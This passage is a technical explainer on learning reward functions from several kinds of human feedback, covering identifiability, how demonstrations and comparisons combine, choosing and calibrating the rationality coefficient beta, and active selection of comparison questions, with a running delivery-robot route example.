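| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | Rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep the order | Not always |

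All six feedback types also leave the rewards of impossible steps undetermined. If the designer doesn't know β, the types in the noisy rows can't determine the reward's scale either.

Error-free demonstrations leave the most open because they show only which actions are best, and not by how much. Formally, a new reward R₂ fits the same demonstrations if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

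for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that were best before. Ψ acts as the new reward's estimate of how good each state is. States that the expert never visits have hardly any constraint on them.

A noisy demonstrator's mistakes carry information about the reward, because people make small mistakes more often than serious ones. But noisy demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, and if the reward depends on where a random step ends up, they reveal only its average over the possible outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for rewards that depend on the state and the action, however rich the data. Demonstrations can determine more when the reward depends on the state alone, because shaping usually makes a step's reward depend on where the action leads, which a state-only reward can't do. In environments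 where this holds for every potential except a constant one, noisy demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the route example, a person who never makes mistakes ranks the routes middle, wide, fast. Any clearance weight between 0.5 and 0.7 gives that ranking, and asking again produces the same answers. The noisy person's percentages narrow that range to a single weight. Picking wide over fast 73% of the time implies that β times the reward gap between them is 1, and picking middle over fast 82% of the time implies 1.5. The first gap is therefore two thirds of the second, and if the weights sum to 1, only a clearance weight of 0.6 gives that ratio.

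Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring exact reward gaps from people's mistake rates relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, and on asking about every pair often enough to measure those rates. Real people's mistakes don't follow a formula, so this method depends on the weakest part of the model.

Error-free rankings can also leave the best choice undetermined when outcomes are random. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 if its door is open and 0 if it's locked, each with probability one half, while a second route always gives the same reward. Someone who compares recordings will rank the open door above the second route and the second route above the locked door, whether the second route gives 0.4 or 0.6. But the shortcut gives 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it if the second route gives 0.4 and avoid it if the second route gives 0.6.

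### When combining types helps

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set for several pieces of feedback as the intersection of the sets for each piece, so it contains only the rewards that fit all the feedback. Adding correct feedback can therefore never enlarge the set, but it may leave it unchanged.

In the route example with error-free answers, a second feedback type can narrow the range of possible weights or add nothing. Let c be the clearance weight, so that the speed weight is 1 − c. A demonstration of the middle route requires 0.7 ≥ 1 − c and 0.7 ≥ c, so c is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the person then prefers the wide route to the fast one, c must be at least 0.5. Together, the two answers put c between 0.5 and 0.7, a narrower range than either gives alone. If the learner had instead asked the person to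 compare the middle and fast routes, the answer would have added nothing, because it would only have required c ≥ 0.3, which the demonstration had already established.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons doesn't determine the junction bonus either. Noisy demonstrations can't reveal any shaping, and noisy comparisons of complete trips from the lobby can't reveal shaping that affects all those trips equally, so together they leave undetermined exactly what the comparisons alone would. Changing the comparisons to include a short fragment that stops at the junction would reveal the bonus.

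Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can rule out reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. For example, noisy demonstrations with a known β determine the reward's scale but can't detect shaping, while error-free comparisons of fragments detect most shaping but can't determine the scale. This pair is slightly artificial, because few people are noisy in one format and perfect in the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same.

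With limited data, mixed feedback can leave much undetermined. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle lying in the lanes of a road. The learner had to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left, and the true difference was 0.39. The learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies (rules for how to act in each state) and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with her true values.

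The rewards that still fit the feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the six pieces of feedback didn't even establish which policy Alice preferred. Lazzati and Metelli's method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be off by 1.64. They generated the feedback at random, and a learner that chose its questions by expected information gain would probably have done better.

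### Feedback as cuts through the space of weights

Larian and colleagues turned these ideas into a geometric comparison of four types: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people never make mistakes. Every answer then has the form

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights, Φ(ξ) now stands for a trajectory's discounted feature totals, and ξ⁺ is the trajectory that the person preferred. In the route example the totals are just the two scores. Each inequality is a half-space constraint, a flat cut through the origin that discards the weights on one side. Several cuts leave a wedge, and Larian and colleagues measure its size within a ball of radius 1. Because a wedge extends outwards from zero, it never fixes the scale.

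Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible reward functions after five queries because a comparison, a correction or a stop cuts the set only once, while a demonstration cuts it once for every alternative action at every state the person passes through.

Larian and colleagues repeated the measurement in the same small grid world with budgets from 1 to 20 queries and 100 random draws of feedback at each budget. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible set at every budget. Comparisons left one nearly as small by 15 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off much earlier. All the cuts from stopping one trajectory involve only the features along that trajectory, so further stops tend to repeat information from earlier ones.

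With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward function the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and then stops. Three propositions state that the feasible set for comparisons (the reward functions consistent with that feedback) lies strictly inside the feasible set for each of the other types. The main step in the proofs is that every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to a comparison between particular trajectories.

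That step alone doesn't justify the word "strictly." The appendix also assumes that some comparison exists which the other type doesn't already imply, which is close to assuming the conclusion. This is reasonable in a varied environment, but it can fail. In the route example, every trip starts in the lobby, so a person could correct any route into any better one. Unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons then leave the same range, 0.5 to 0.7, while demonstrations leave 0.3 to 0.7.

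The advantage over corrections therefore comes from comparing trajectories with different starting points, and it disappears when two answers always share a prompt.

The first proposition can fail when trajectories tie, because Larian and colleagues' set for comparisons uses only pairs in which one trajectory is truly better. Suppose the person's clearance weight, c, is exactly 0.7, so that the middle and wide routes are both worth 0.7. Someone who demonstrates both routes shows that each is at least as good as the other, which is true only if c = 0.7. The strict comparisons show only that both routes beat the fast one, which leaves any c from 0.5 to 1, so here the demonstrations narrow down the weight more. Ties are common in grid worlds, but letting people answer "equally good" repairs the proposition.

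The formulas for the correction and stop sets also omit a necessary condition. As printed, the correction formula covers every pair of trajectories with the same start, in both orders, so only a reward that values all trajectories with the same start equally could satisfy it. The propositions make sense if the corrected trajectory must truly be better than the original, and stopping better than carrying on.

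The assumption that people never make mistakes matters most in practice. Suppose the person demonstrates the middle route, then misclicks and picks fast over wide. The learner then restricts c to between 0.3 and 0.5, permanently ruling out the true value of 0.6. A later correct answer, wide over fast, leaves only c = 0.5. A posterior with a finite β would lower the probability of the true weights after the misclick and raise it again after the correct answer.

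The linear reward has a similar weakness. If the person also cares about noise and the robot has no feature for it, eventually no weights may fit all their answers. The ranking at five queries also depends on the units of the features, since rescaling one of them changes the size of every wedge. The propositions about one set lying inside another don't depend on the units.

### A second environment

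Suppose now that every route through the building is equally noisy at night. No demonstration, comparison, correction or stop there can show how much the person minds noise, because the weight on noise never affects which route is better. In a second building with one quiet route and one loud one, a single choice between them gives some evidence of how much the person minds noise.

Larian and colleagues prove this in general for linear rewards. If trajectories in the second environment can differ in their features in a way that is not a linear combination of the feature differences possible in the first, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The proof moves the true weights in a direction that the first environment never tests, far enough to reverse a preference in the second.

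Ambiguity can also remain when an environment varies every feature. The first building's three routes differ in both speed and clearance, yet error-free feedback can only narrow c to between 0.5 and 0.7. A second building might have the middle route and a new one scored (0.4, 0.95). Under the true weights, the new route is worth 0.73 and the middle route 0.70. A robot that had settled on c = 0.5 would value the new route at 0.675 and take the middle route, for a regret of 0.03. If the person demonstrates the new route, that rules out every value of c below about 0.55.

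Larian and colleagues checked how common this is by sampling 200 layouts of a tiny grid with two features. After all the optimal demonstrations, the wedge of feasible weights was thin in some layouts and wide in others.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that when a reward depends on the next state, demonstrations reveal only its average over the outcomes in the training environment. If those outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, the learned reward's average there could be almost anything.

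Larian and colleagues built a teaching algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), that chooses environments as well as feedback. It lists every distinct cut that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most cuts not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same greedy way.

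The experiments used 50 grid worlds and 50 lava mazes, held out 10 of each from teaching, and averaged results over ten runs. The baseline spread the same number of queries at random across environments. On the held-out grid worlds, HSCOT reached zero regret with each of the four feedback types, while the baseline's regret was substantially higher with all four.

Larian and colleagues' maps of all 50 lava mazes show that HSCOT had a mean regret of 0.000 for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections but 0.188 for stops, although the paper describes its held-out regret as near zero. HSCOT also needed more mazes for stops, 12.0 on average compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

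Larian and colleagues also paired demonstrations with each of the other types, and HSCOT again came close to zero regret. But it had already reached zero in the grid worlds with a single type, so that test could not show a benefit from combining types. The low regret came from choosing the environments well. HSCOT also relies on a teacher who knows the true reward and how every training environment works, so its results show how much well-chosen feedback could achieve. A learner that has to find the reward itself should do worse.

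*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner that harder task, using only demonstrations. The paper cites work showing that noisy demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Its learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests them wherever the best behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward it still knows least about.

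The method learned a reward that transferred as well as the baselines' with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is linear and that the learner already knows the demonstrator's β. If the learner's β is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the behaviour the learner assumed.

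## How much should the learner trust each feedback type?

A learner that combines feedback types needs a β for each one, which sets how much a response changes its beliefs. In the route example, a person who picks the wide route over the fast one multiplies the learner's odds of "clearance" against "speed" by e^β. That is a factor of 1.1 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 10.

Suppose people steer the delivery robot with a stiff joystick but compare two recordings with one click. Someone whose reward is "clearance" aims for the wide route, slips, and demonstrates the fast one. Later they watch recordings of both routes and pick the wide one. If the learner starts with equal priors, its conclusion depends on the β values for demonstrations and comparisons.

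| β for demonstrations | β for comparisons | Speed | Balanced | Clearance | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Middle |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 | Wide |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 | Fast |

If the learner gives both feedback types the same trust value, the joystick slip and the click cancel out. The learner picks the right route if it trusts the click more than the joystick, but if it trusts the joystick more, it sends the robot down the route this person likes least.

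*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, reports that most earlier work either left the rationality level β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every feedback type. The paper then measures how much this harms the learned rewards.

### Why guessing too high is worse than guessing too low

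Suppose the "clearance" person compares the wide and fast routes ten times and picks the wide one eight times. Picking the better route 80% of the time when the reward gap is 1 means their true β is 1.39. The learner isn't given this value and assumes a different one.

| Assumed β | Odds after the ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 1 for "clearance" over "balanced" |
| 1.39 (true) | 6.9 to 1 for "clearance" over "balanced" |
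| 5 | 23 to 1 for "balanced" over "clearance" |
| 10 | About 470,000 to 1 for "balanced" over "clearance" |

Guessing β too low leaves the learner less sure of the right answer, while guessing too high makes it sure of a wrong one. At β = 10, a person whose reward is "clearance" would pick the fast route about once in 22,000 tries. Two such slips would be nearly impossible, so the learner finds it more likely that the person doesn't care which route they take and chose at random.

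Ghosal and colleagues support this asymmetry with three propositions, but the proofs are less rigorous than the wording suggests. According to one, if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate (a candidate that gives the feedback the highest possible probability) whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong, because the proof drops the denominator of the response model. In the first route example, a "balanced" person who never errs would pick the middle route over the fast one, yet that choice fitted "clearance" slightly better than "balanced". A weaker claim holds, which is that under the true reward, the choice of a person who never errs is always at least as probable as any other option. A low β therefore never comes close to ruling out the true reward, and better-chosen questions can still find it.

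Another proposition is that the learner grows more confident as its β rises. This is generally true, but the proof covers only β = 0, where the learner ignores the feedback, and infinite β, where it treats each choice as a hard constraint. Between these values, raising β can make the learner less confident. For example, if the human chooses a wide route that is far better than the fast one under one candidate reward function and barely better under another, a moderate β favours the first candidate, while an infinite β makes the two equally likely again.

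The remaining proposition concerns mistakes. If the person chooses c when the best option was c*, then the probability of that choice under the true reward r* satisfies

P(c | r*, β) ≤ exp(−β · (r*(c*) − r*(c)))

The ceiling falls exponentially as β rises, and it falls faster for worse mistakes. For a "clearance" person who picks the fast route over the wide one, the ceiling is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10. The probability itself can rise slightly before it falls. A "clearance" person demonstrates the middle route 33% of the time at β = 0, 35% at β = 1 and 18% at β = 5.

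So a designer who is unsure of β should guess low. This is fairly safe with one feedback type, but with several, underestimating β for the reliable type gives the others more influence. In the joystick table, the learner in the last row assumed a β for comparisons that was ten times too low, and it did worse than any other learner.

### Measuring β with known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell the person what the reward is, ask them to give feedback as if that reward were their own, and choose the β that makes the responses most probable. Because the reward is known, β is the only unknown and can't be confused with the scale of the reward.

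The test used a grid world of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, where the reward is a number for each colour. Calibration used four randomly chosen rewards with five responses to each, or 20 responses per feedback type. The learner then received five responses about an unknown reward. Its resulting behaviour was scored by regret, on a scale where 0 is as good as the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random behaviour.

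When simulated people followed the exponential formula, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. A learner using the fitted β did nearly as well as one that knew the true β. A learner with β fixed at 1 did much worse when people were very noisy. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, its regret was about as low as the others', but its reward estimates were less accurate, which could matter if someone reused the reward elsewhere.

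The researchers also simulated people with three biases. Each simulated person had β = 1, but applied it to a distorted sense of value.

- A myopic person discounts future rewards too heavily.
- A person with the extremal bias puts too much weight on the most intense moment of a trajectory.
- An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimates it.

Fitting β helped with myopic and extremal demonstrations. When demonstrations had both biases, regret was 0.37 for the fixed β, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of the biases, though the margins of error were about 0.1. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons over part of the range, but made no significant difference for myopic stops.

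Calibrating β didn't help when the person was optimistic. The best β changed a lot from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on four rewards didn't carry over to a fifth. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no reward and no β reproduced the person's behaviour well. With extreme myopia, the exponential formula fitted the behaviour closely and β was stable across rewards, but all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't guarantee that the learner will find the right reward.

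*Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares a learner that knows which bias the person has with one that assumes the exponential formula at β = 10. Making the wrong assumption hurt learning far more than the differences between the biases did. Because 10 is a high value, some of the harm may come from overconfidence and some from missing the bias. Ghosal and colleagues' check on myopic demonstrations also suggests that overconfidence plays a part. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the uncalibrated learner closer to the calibrated one, and raising it to 5 pushed it further away.

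### Which type tells the learner most

The value of β also determines which type of feedback is worth asking for. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average number of bits by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A demonstration can be more informative than other types because the person chooses from every possible trajectory, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only when people are reliable. When β was equally low for every type, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations.

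The same reversal appears in the route example, with equal priors and a comparison between the fast and wide routes.

| β for both types | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 0.63 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 1.08 bits | 0.67 bits |

A noisy demonstrator often ends up on the middle route, which gives the learner little evidence about whether their reward function is "speed" or "clearance". The comparison leaves out that route, so the person must choose between the two routes that distinguish those candidates. A reliable demonstrator picks the middle route mainly because their reward function is "balanced", so the learner gets more information from a choice among all three routes than from a yes-or-no answer.

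Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a toy world that has the same structure, where each direction of the reward has two extreme options and many cautious ones. The more cautious options there are, the less informative a noisy demonstration is. But with comparisons, the learner must guess which direction to ask about, and if the reward has many directions, most comparisons concern something the person doesn't care about.

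A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, to pick the question and to interpret the answer. To separate the two uses, the researchers simulated people with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. They gave the learner either the true values or a default for each use. The right β mattered most for picking questions, because the default made comparisons look much less reliable than they were. Another test set the default to 10 and the true values to 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. There, the right β mattered more for interpreting answers, because the learner asked mostly for demonstrations either way but overestimated their reliability when it used the default. When the default was too high for every type and comparisons were the most reliable, both uses mattered.

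In a user study in the same grid world, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. Compared with β = 1, the fitted values gave significantly lower regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner choosing between the two types (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people already answered almost perfectly.

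The study supports using a different β for each type, but its design made such a difference likely. The demonstration controls ran at six steps a second and kept the agent sliding if the person didn't press a key, while people could take as long as they liked over comparisons. Everyone gave all their demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the comparisons. The 35 trials came from only seven people, who weren't expressing their own preferences because the reward was shown on the screen. The study did not include stops.

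### Weights set by hand

Many systems have no explicit β for each type. Instead, they multiply each type's loss by a weight that the designer picks, then add the results. Changing a weight has a different effect from changing β. When a person picks wide over fast, "balanced" gives that answer a probability of 50% at any β, so one answer can favour "clearance" over "balanced" by at most 2 to 1, however reliable the person is. If the designer keeps β at 1 and multiplies the comparison loss by 10, the same answer favours "clearance" by 45 to 1, as though the person had given it ten times.

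A loss weight thus sets how many copies of a response to count, and β measures how reliable the response is. Setting weights by hand assumes the designer knows how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. Baur and colleagues argue that with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, even someone who knew the noise levels would generally have no principled way to choose the weights.

Baur and colleagues' own method leaves the weighting to the response models, but they also set the β values in those models by hand. In their grid worlds, they set the learner's β to 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations, the same values that generated the simulated feedback. To test the effect of badly wrong values, they made the simulated people almost random, with a β of 0.01 for comparisons or 0.1 for demonstrations, and left the learner's values unchanged.

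With the other types intact, corrupted comparisons reduced the learner's return by 10% or less, while corrupted demonstrations left it with 38% of its return in one grid world and 50% in another. An inflated β therefore did the most harm for demonstrations, the type with the fewest responses. The learner had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Errors in coin-flip comparisons probably point in many directions and partly cancel, while the learner treats a demonstration's single path as a long run of near-certain choices.

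### When nobody knows the true reward

Calibration needs a person who can act as if an assigned reward were their own. Ghosal and colleagues admit that this favours simplicity over practicality. It has worked in some settings, such as a driving simulator, but seems harder for a labeller judging essays. They could pretend to care only about brevity, but they may be more or less consistent when doing so than when judging quality.

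The alternative is to infer β and the reward together:

P(R, β_d, β_c | D) ∝ P(R) · P(β_d) · P(β_c) · P(demonstrations | R, β_d) · P(comparisons | R, β_c)

The learner sums over the β values to get its beliefs about the reward. Even three answers can tell it something about the person's reliability without it knowing what the person wants, because people who hold some reward tend to answer consistently. Suppose someone compares all three pairs of routes and prefers fast to middle, middle to wide, and wide to fast. No reward makes this cycle likely, and averaged over the three candidate rewards, the answers are 3.3 times as probable at β = 0.5 as at β = 5. If the person instead consistently ranks the routes wide, middle, fast, the answers are 2.3 times as probable at β = 5 as at β = 0.5.

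*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) tested joint inference on simulated people. Joint inference estimated β more accurately than a learner that assumed everyone had the same reward, and only its estimates improved with more demonstrations. A learner that assumes a shared reward mistakes differences in preferences for a lack of skill.

Joint inference needs a fixed unit for the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies players in competitive games, notes that using the wrong value for the players' randomness systematically biases the scale of the recovered reward. It also assumes that whatever the model can't explain is noise, which is often false.

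*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this weakness to detect when a robot's reward may be missing something people care about. The robot arm carried a cup, and its reward had terms for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, and ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β on the right reward. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the reward had no term, β was low for every candidate reward.

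A low β can therefore mean that the person was careless or that the reward function is missing something. The difference may not matter much for weighting, since either way the response gives little information about the candidate reward functions. But a high β doesn't show that the reward is right. From another starting position, some people who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

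For corrections, Bobu and colleagues found a way to estimate β without first knowing the reward. The robot looks at how a push changed the trajectory's features and works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect. Its estimate is

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on effort. On a seven-joint arm with λ = 1, a push with a squared effort of 1.1 where 1 would have done gives β = 35. A squared effort of 3 gives 1.75. A person who pushes sideways and lowers the cup only by accident was probably not trying to lower the cup.

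In a study with 12 new participants, the robot scaled down its updates when this estimate was low. When people corrected a feature the robot knew about, regret was the same as with a fixed β. When they corrected one it didn't know about, such as the tilt of the cup, regret was significantly lower, and people reported having to undo fewer things the robot had learned wrongly. To learn which values of β count as low, the robot still needed prior calibration data from people who had been told what to correct, but the person being helped doesn't have to provide it.

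*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own β, rather than using one β per feedback type. Each β represents how much attention the person paid to that feature. The robot collects some demonstrations without guidance and others after pointing out features it is unsure about. It fits a separate list of β values to each set, but a single reward to both. If someone demonstrates the fast route without thinking about clearance, a β near 0 for clearance stops the learner from concluding that they don't mind brushing past people.

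*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) similarly uses a separate β for each feature in each comparison question. The robot sets these values before it asks, based on where it expects the person to look, so the answers can't correct a wrong guess about attention.

A designer can also weight each feedback type by how uncertain its reward model is, for instance by how much several copies of the model disagree. This assumes that the copies disagree more when the person is less reliable, but someone who makes the same mistake every time will produce copies that agree. The uncertainty also depends on the β used in training. Baur and colleagues' learner was most certain along the demonstrated path, yet a wrong β hurt it most when it learned from demonstrations.

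*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that, under assumptions it argues are reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. An approximate β is therefore worth having. When even an approximate β is unavailable, the asymmetry between high and low guesses suggests shrinking every feedback type's β by the same factor, which roughly preserves their relative influence. In the joystick example, halving both well-chosen values to 0.25 and 2.5 leaves "clearance" at 0.58, and the robot still takes the wide route.

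## Why do many methods start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons?

A learner with a β for each feedback type can weigh whatever evidence it receives, but its designer still has to decide what to collect first. The most common approach is to start with a few demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ChatGPT's developers also did this. They first trained the model to imitate good responses and then fine-tuned it on human feedback.

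The argument for starting with demonstrations is that one demonstration can provide more information than one comparison. A comparison gives at most one bit, so a learner needs at least ten to identify the right reward among 1,000 equally likely candidates, even if the person comparing never errs. One demonstration, chosen from a thousand possible trajectories, could in principle be enough.

In practice, demonstrations rarely settle the whole reward function. A demonstration is only as good as the person's control of the robot, and the learner can't choose what it covers. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, but the learner picks both trajectories, so it can target whatever is still unclear.

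### A starting belief from demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) turned this argument into a robot-learning method called DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · Φ(ξ), and the learner begins with every weight vector of length 1 or less equally likely. After n demonstrations its belief is

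P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ exp(β_D · w · (Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)))

where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrations' feature totals gain probability. Each later comparison updates this belief in the usual way.

The formula omits the denominator of the response model, which Hoegerman and Losey showed is safe only in special cases. The starting belief therefore favours any feature on which the demonstration scores highly, even if every possible trajectory scores just as highly on it. This is a reason to keep β_D low that doesn't depend on the person's skill.

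### Choosing the next comparison

Palan and colleagues' learner asks the person to compare the two trajectories for which the answer should cut the most probability from its belief before rescaling, a criterion known as volume removal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020; journal version 2022) that this criterion gives the top score to a useless question, one that offers two copies of the same trajectory. The learner can't predict which copy the person will pick, and volume removal gives high scores to questions with unpredictable answers.

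Bıyık and colleagues replace it with expected information gain, which they write as a difference:

gain = (the learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty when answering)

The second term penalizes questions that the person would find hard to answer. In their driving example, a car estimates that someone's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 mph. It could split that range in half by asking the person to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but nobody can feel the difference, so the answer would be nearly random.

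The route example illustrates both criteria. With β = 2, a demonstration of the middle route moved the belief to 0.30 for "speed", 0.40 for "balanced" and 0.30 for "clearance".

| Question | Predicted answers | Volume removal score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide or fast? | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 bits |
| Middle or fast? | 59% / 41% | 0.49 | 0.09 bits |
| Middle or wide? | 59% / 41% | 0.49 | 0.09 bits |
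| Middle or the same middle? | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first and last questions the same score. Information gain scores the first much higher, because people who prioritize speed and people who prioritize clearance would each answer it with some confidence, but differently.

With continuous weights, the learner can't list the candidates, so it draws M samples of w from its belief and computes

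gain ≈ (1/M) Σ P(q | w) · log₂[ M · P(q | w) / Σ P(q | w′) ]

where the outer sum runs over each answer q and each sample w, and the inner one over all the samples w′. A question scores well when the samples make confident predictions that disagree with one another. Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 precomputed random pairs for the best question at each round.

They also tested the questions with 15 people using two simulators and 12 using a real robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal ones in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the simulators, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from the information-gain questions. However, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people who keep getting easy questions can underestimate what the robot has learned.

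### Order and stopping

Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations followed by comparisons the learner chooses give at least as much information as the reverse order. The total information is what the demonstrations provide plus what the answers add to that. What the demonstrations provide doesn't depend on when they arrive. The answers add at least as much if the learner sees the demonstrations before choosing its questions, because it can still choose any question it would have chosen without them.

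This reasoning holds for one question. For a series of questions, the proof states the inequality without justifying it. The learner chooses each question by looking only one step ahead, so a better first question could in principle lead to a worse pair. The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any point, which ignores the option of asking for one in a situation that the comparisons have shown to be unclear. It further assumes that the learner will collect both types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than equally noisy demonstrations, which is a reason not to treat the order as fixed.

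In simulation, starting with the demonstration gave consistently but only slightly better estimates of the reward weights than starting with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 100 random rewards in each of four environments, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Leaving out the demonstration hurt the estimates much more than changing the order did, especially in the early rounds. The simulated demonstrator always supplied the best trajectory in the pool, so the test didn't measure the effect of a poor demonstration.

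A second theorem covers when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, measured in the same units as information, the learner should stop as soon as no available question is expected to provide enough information to offset its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 bits per question in the route example. The robot asks "wide or fast?", which is expected to provide 0.29 bits. After either answer, the best remaining question is the same one, which is now expected to provide only 0.20 bits, so the robot stops.

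The proof assumes that a question is worth no more later than it is now, on average, because answers about the same reward give overlapping information. This holds when the questions are fixed in advance, but a learner that chooses its second question after hearing the first answer can do better than the proof allows. For instance, the first answer may show which of two follow-ups the person has an opinion about, so the first question and a follow-up can be worth asking together even if neither is worth asking alone. The rule is therefore not always optimal, but it is a sensible default, and in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations it stopped close to the best point.

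### How many comparisons a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. They scored the learner by the average cosine similarity between its sampled weights and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the learner reached a score that comparisons alone took 30 comparisons to match in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so it's unclear where the two larger figures come from. By these figures, one demonstration, which takes a few minutes, replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

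More demonstrations didn't reliably help. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task and, for about the first ten questions, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three worked worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which were harder to produce for the arm, and recommend starting with one.

They then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and clear of a block. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. These two amounts of feedback taught a simulated learner about equally well. People judged the robot trained on both types of feedback to be better at the task and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for each). They didn't find it significantly easier (p = 0.30), partly because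 the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

The robot trained on demonstrations alone often failed. In several cases it put too much weight on avoiding the block, and it stopped reaching for the goal at all when the researchers moved the block closer. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, so demonstrations were bound to look bad in this test. The study also had no group that gave only comparisons, so the evidence for starting with demonstrations comes entirely from simulated users.

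### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the recipe with neural networks in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent couldn't see the game score. Demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who recorded between three and nine episodes per game, and training went as follows:

1. The agent learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. It plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from that play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
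3. A reward model trains on these comparisons, and the agent goes over the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards.
4. For 500 rounds, the agent plays, the annotator compares new clips and the reward model retrains, for up to 6,800 comparisons in total.

The demonstrations thus first shaped the agent's behaviour, not its reward. In one variant, the researchers also added them to the comparison data. They paired each early clip of the agent's play with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration as better, which increased the total from 500 human labels to 1,500 labels.

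In most runs the "annotator" was a program that used the true game score. The table gives average scores with the full 6,800 comparisons. The last column includes the automatic labels.

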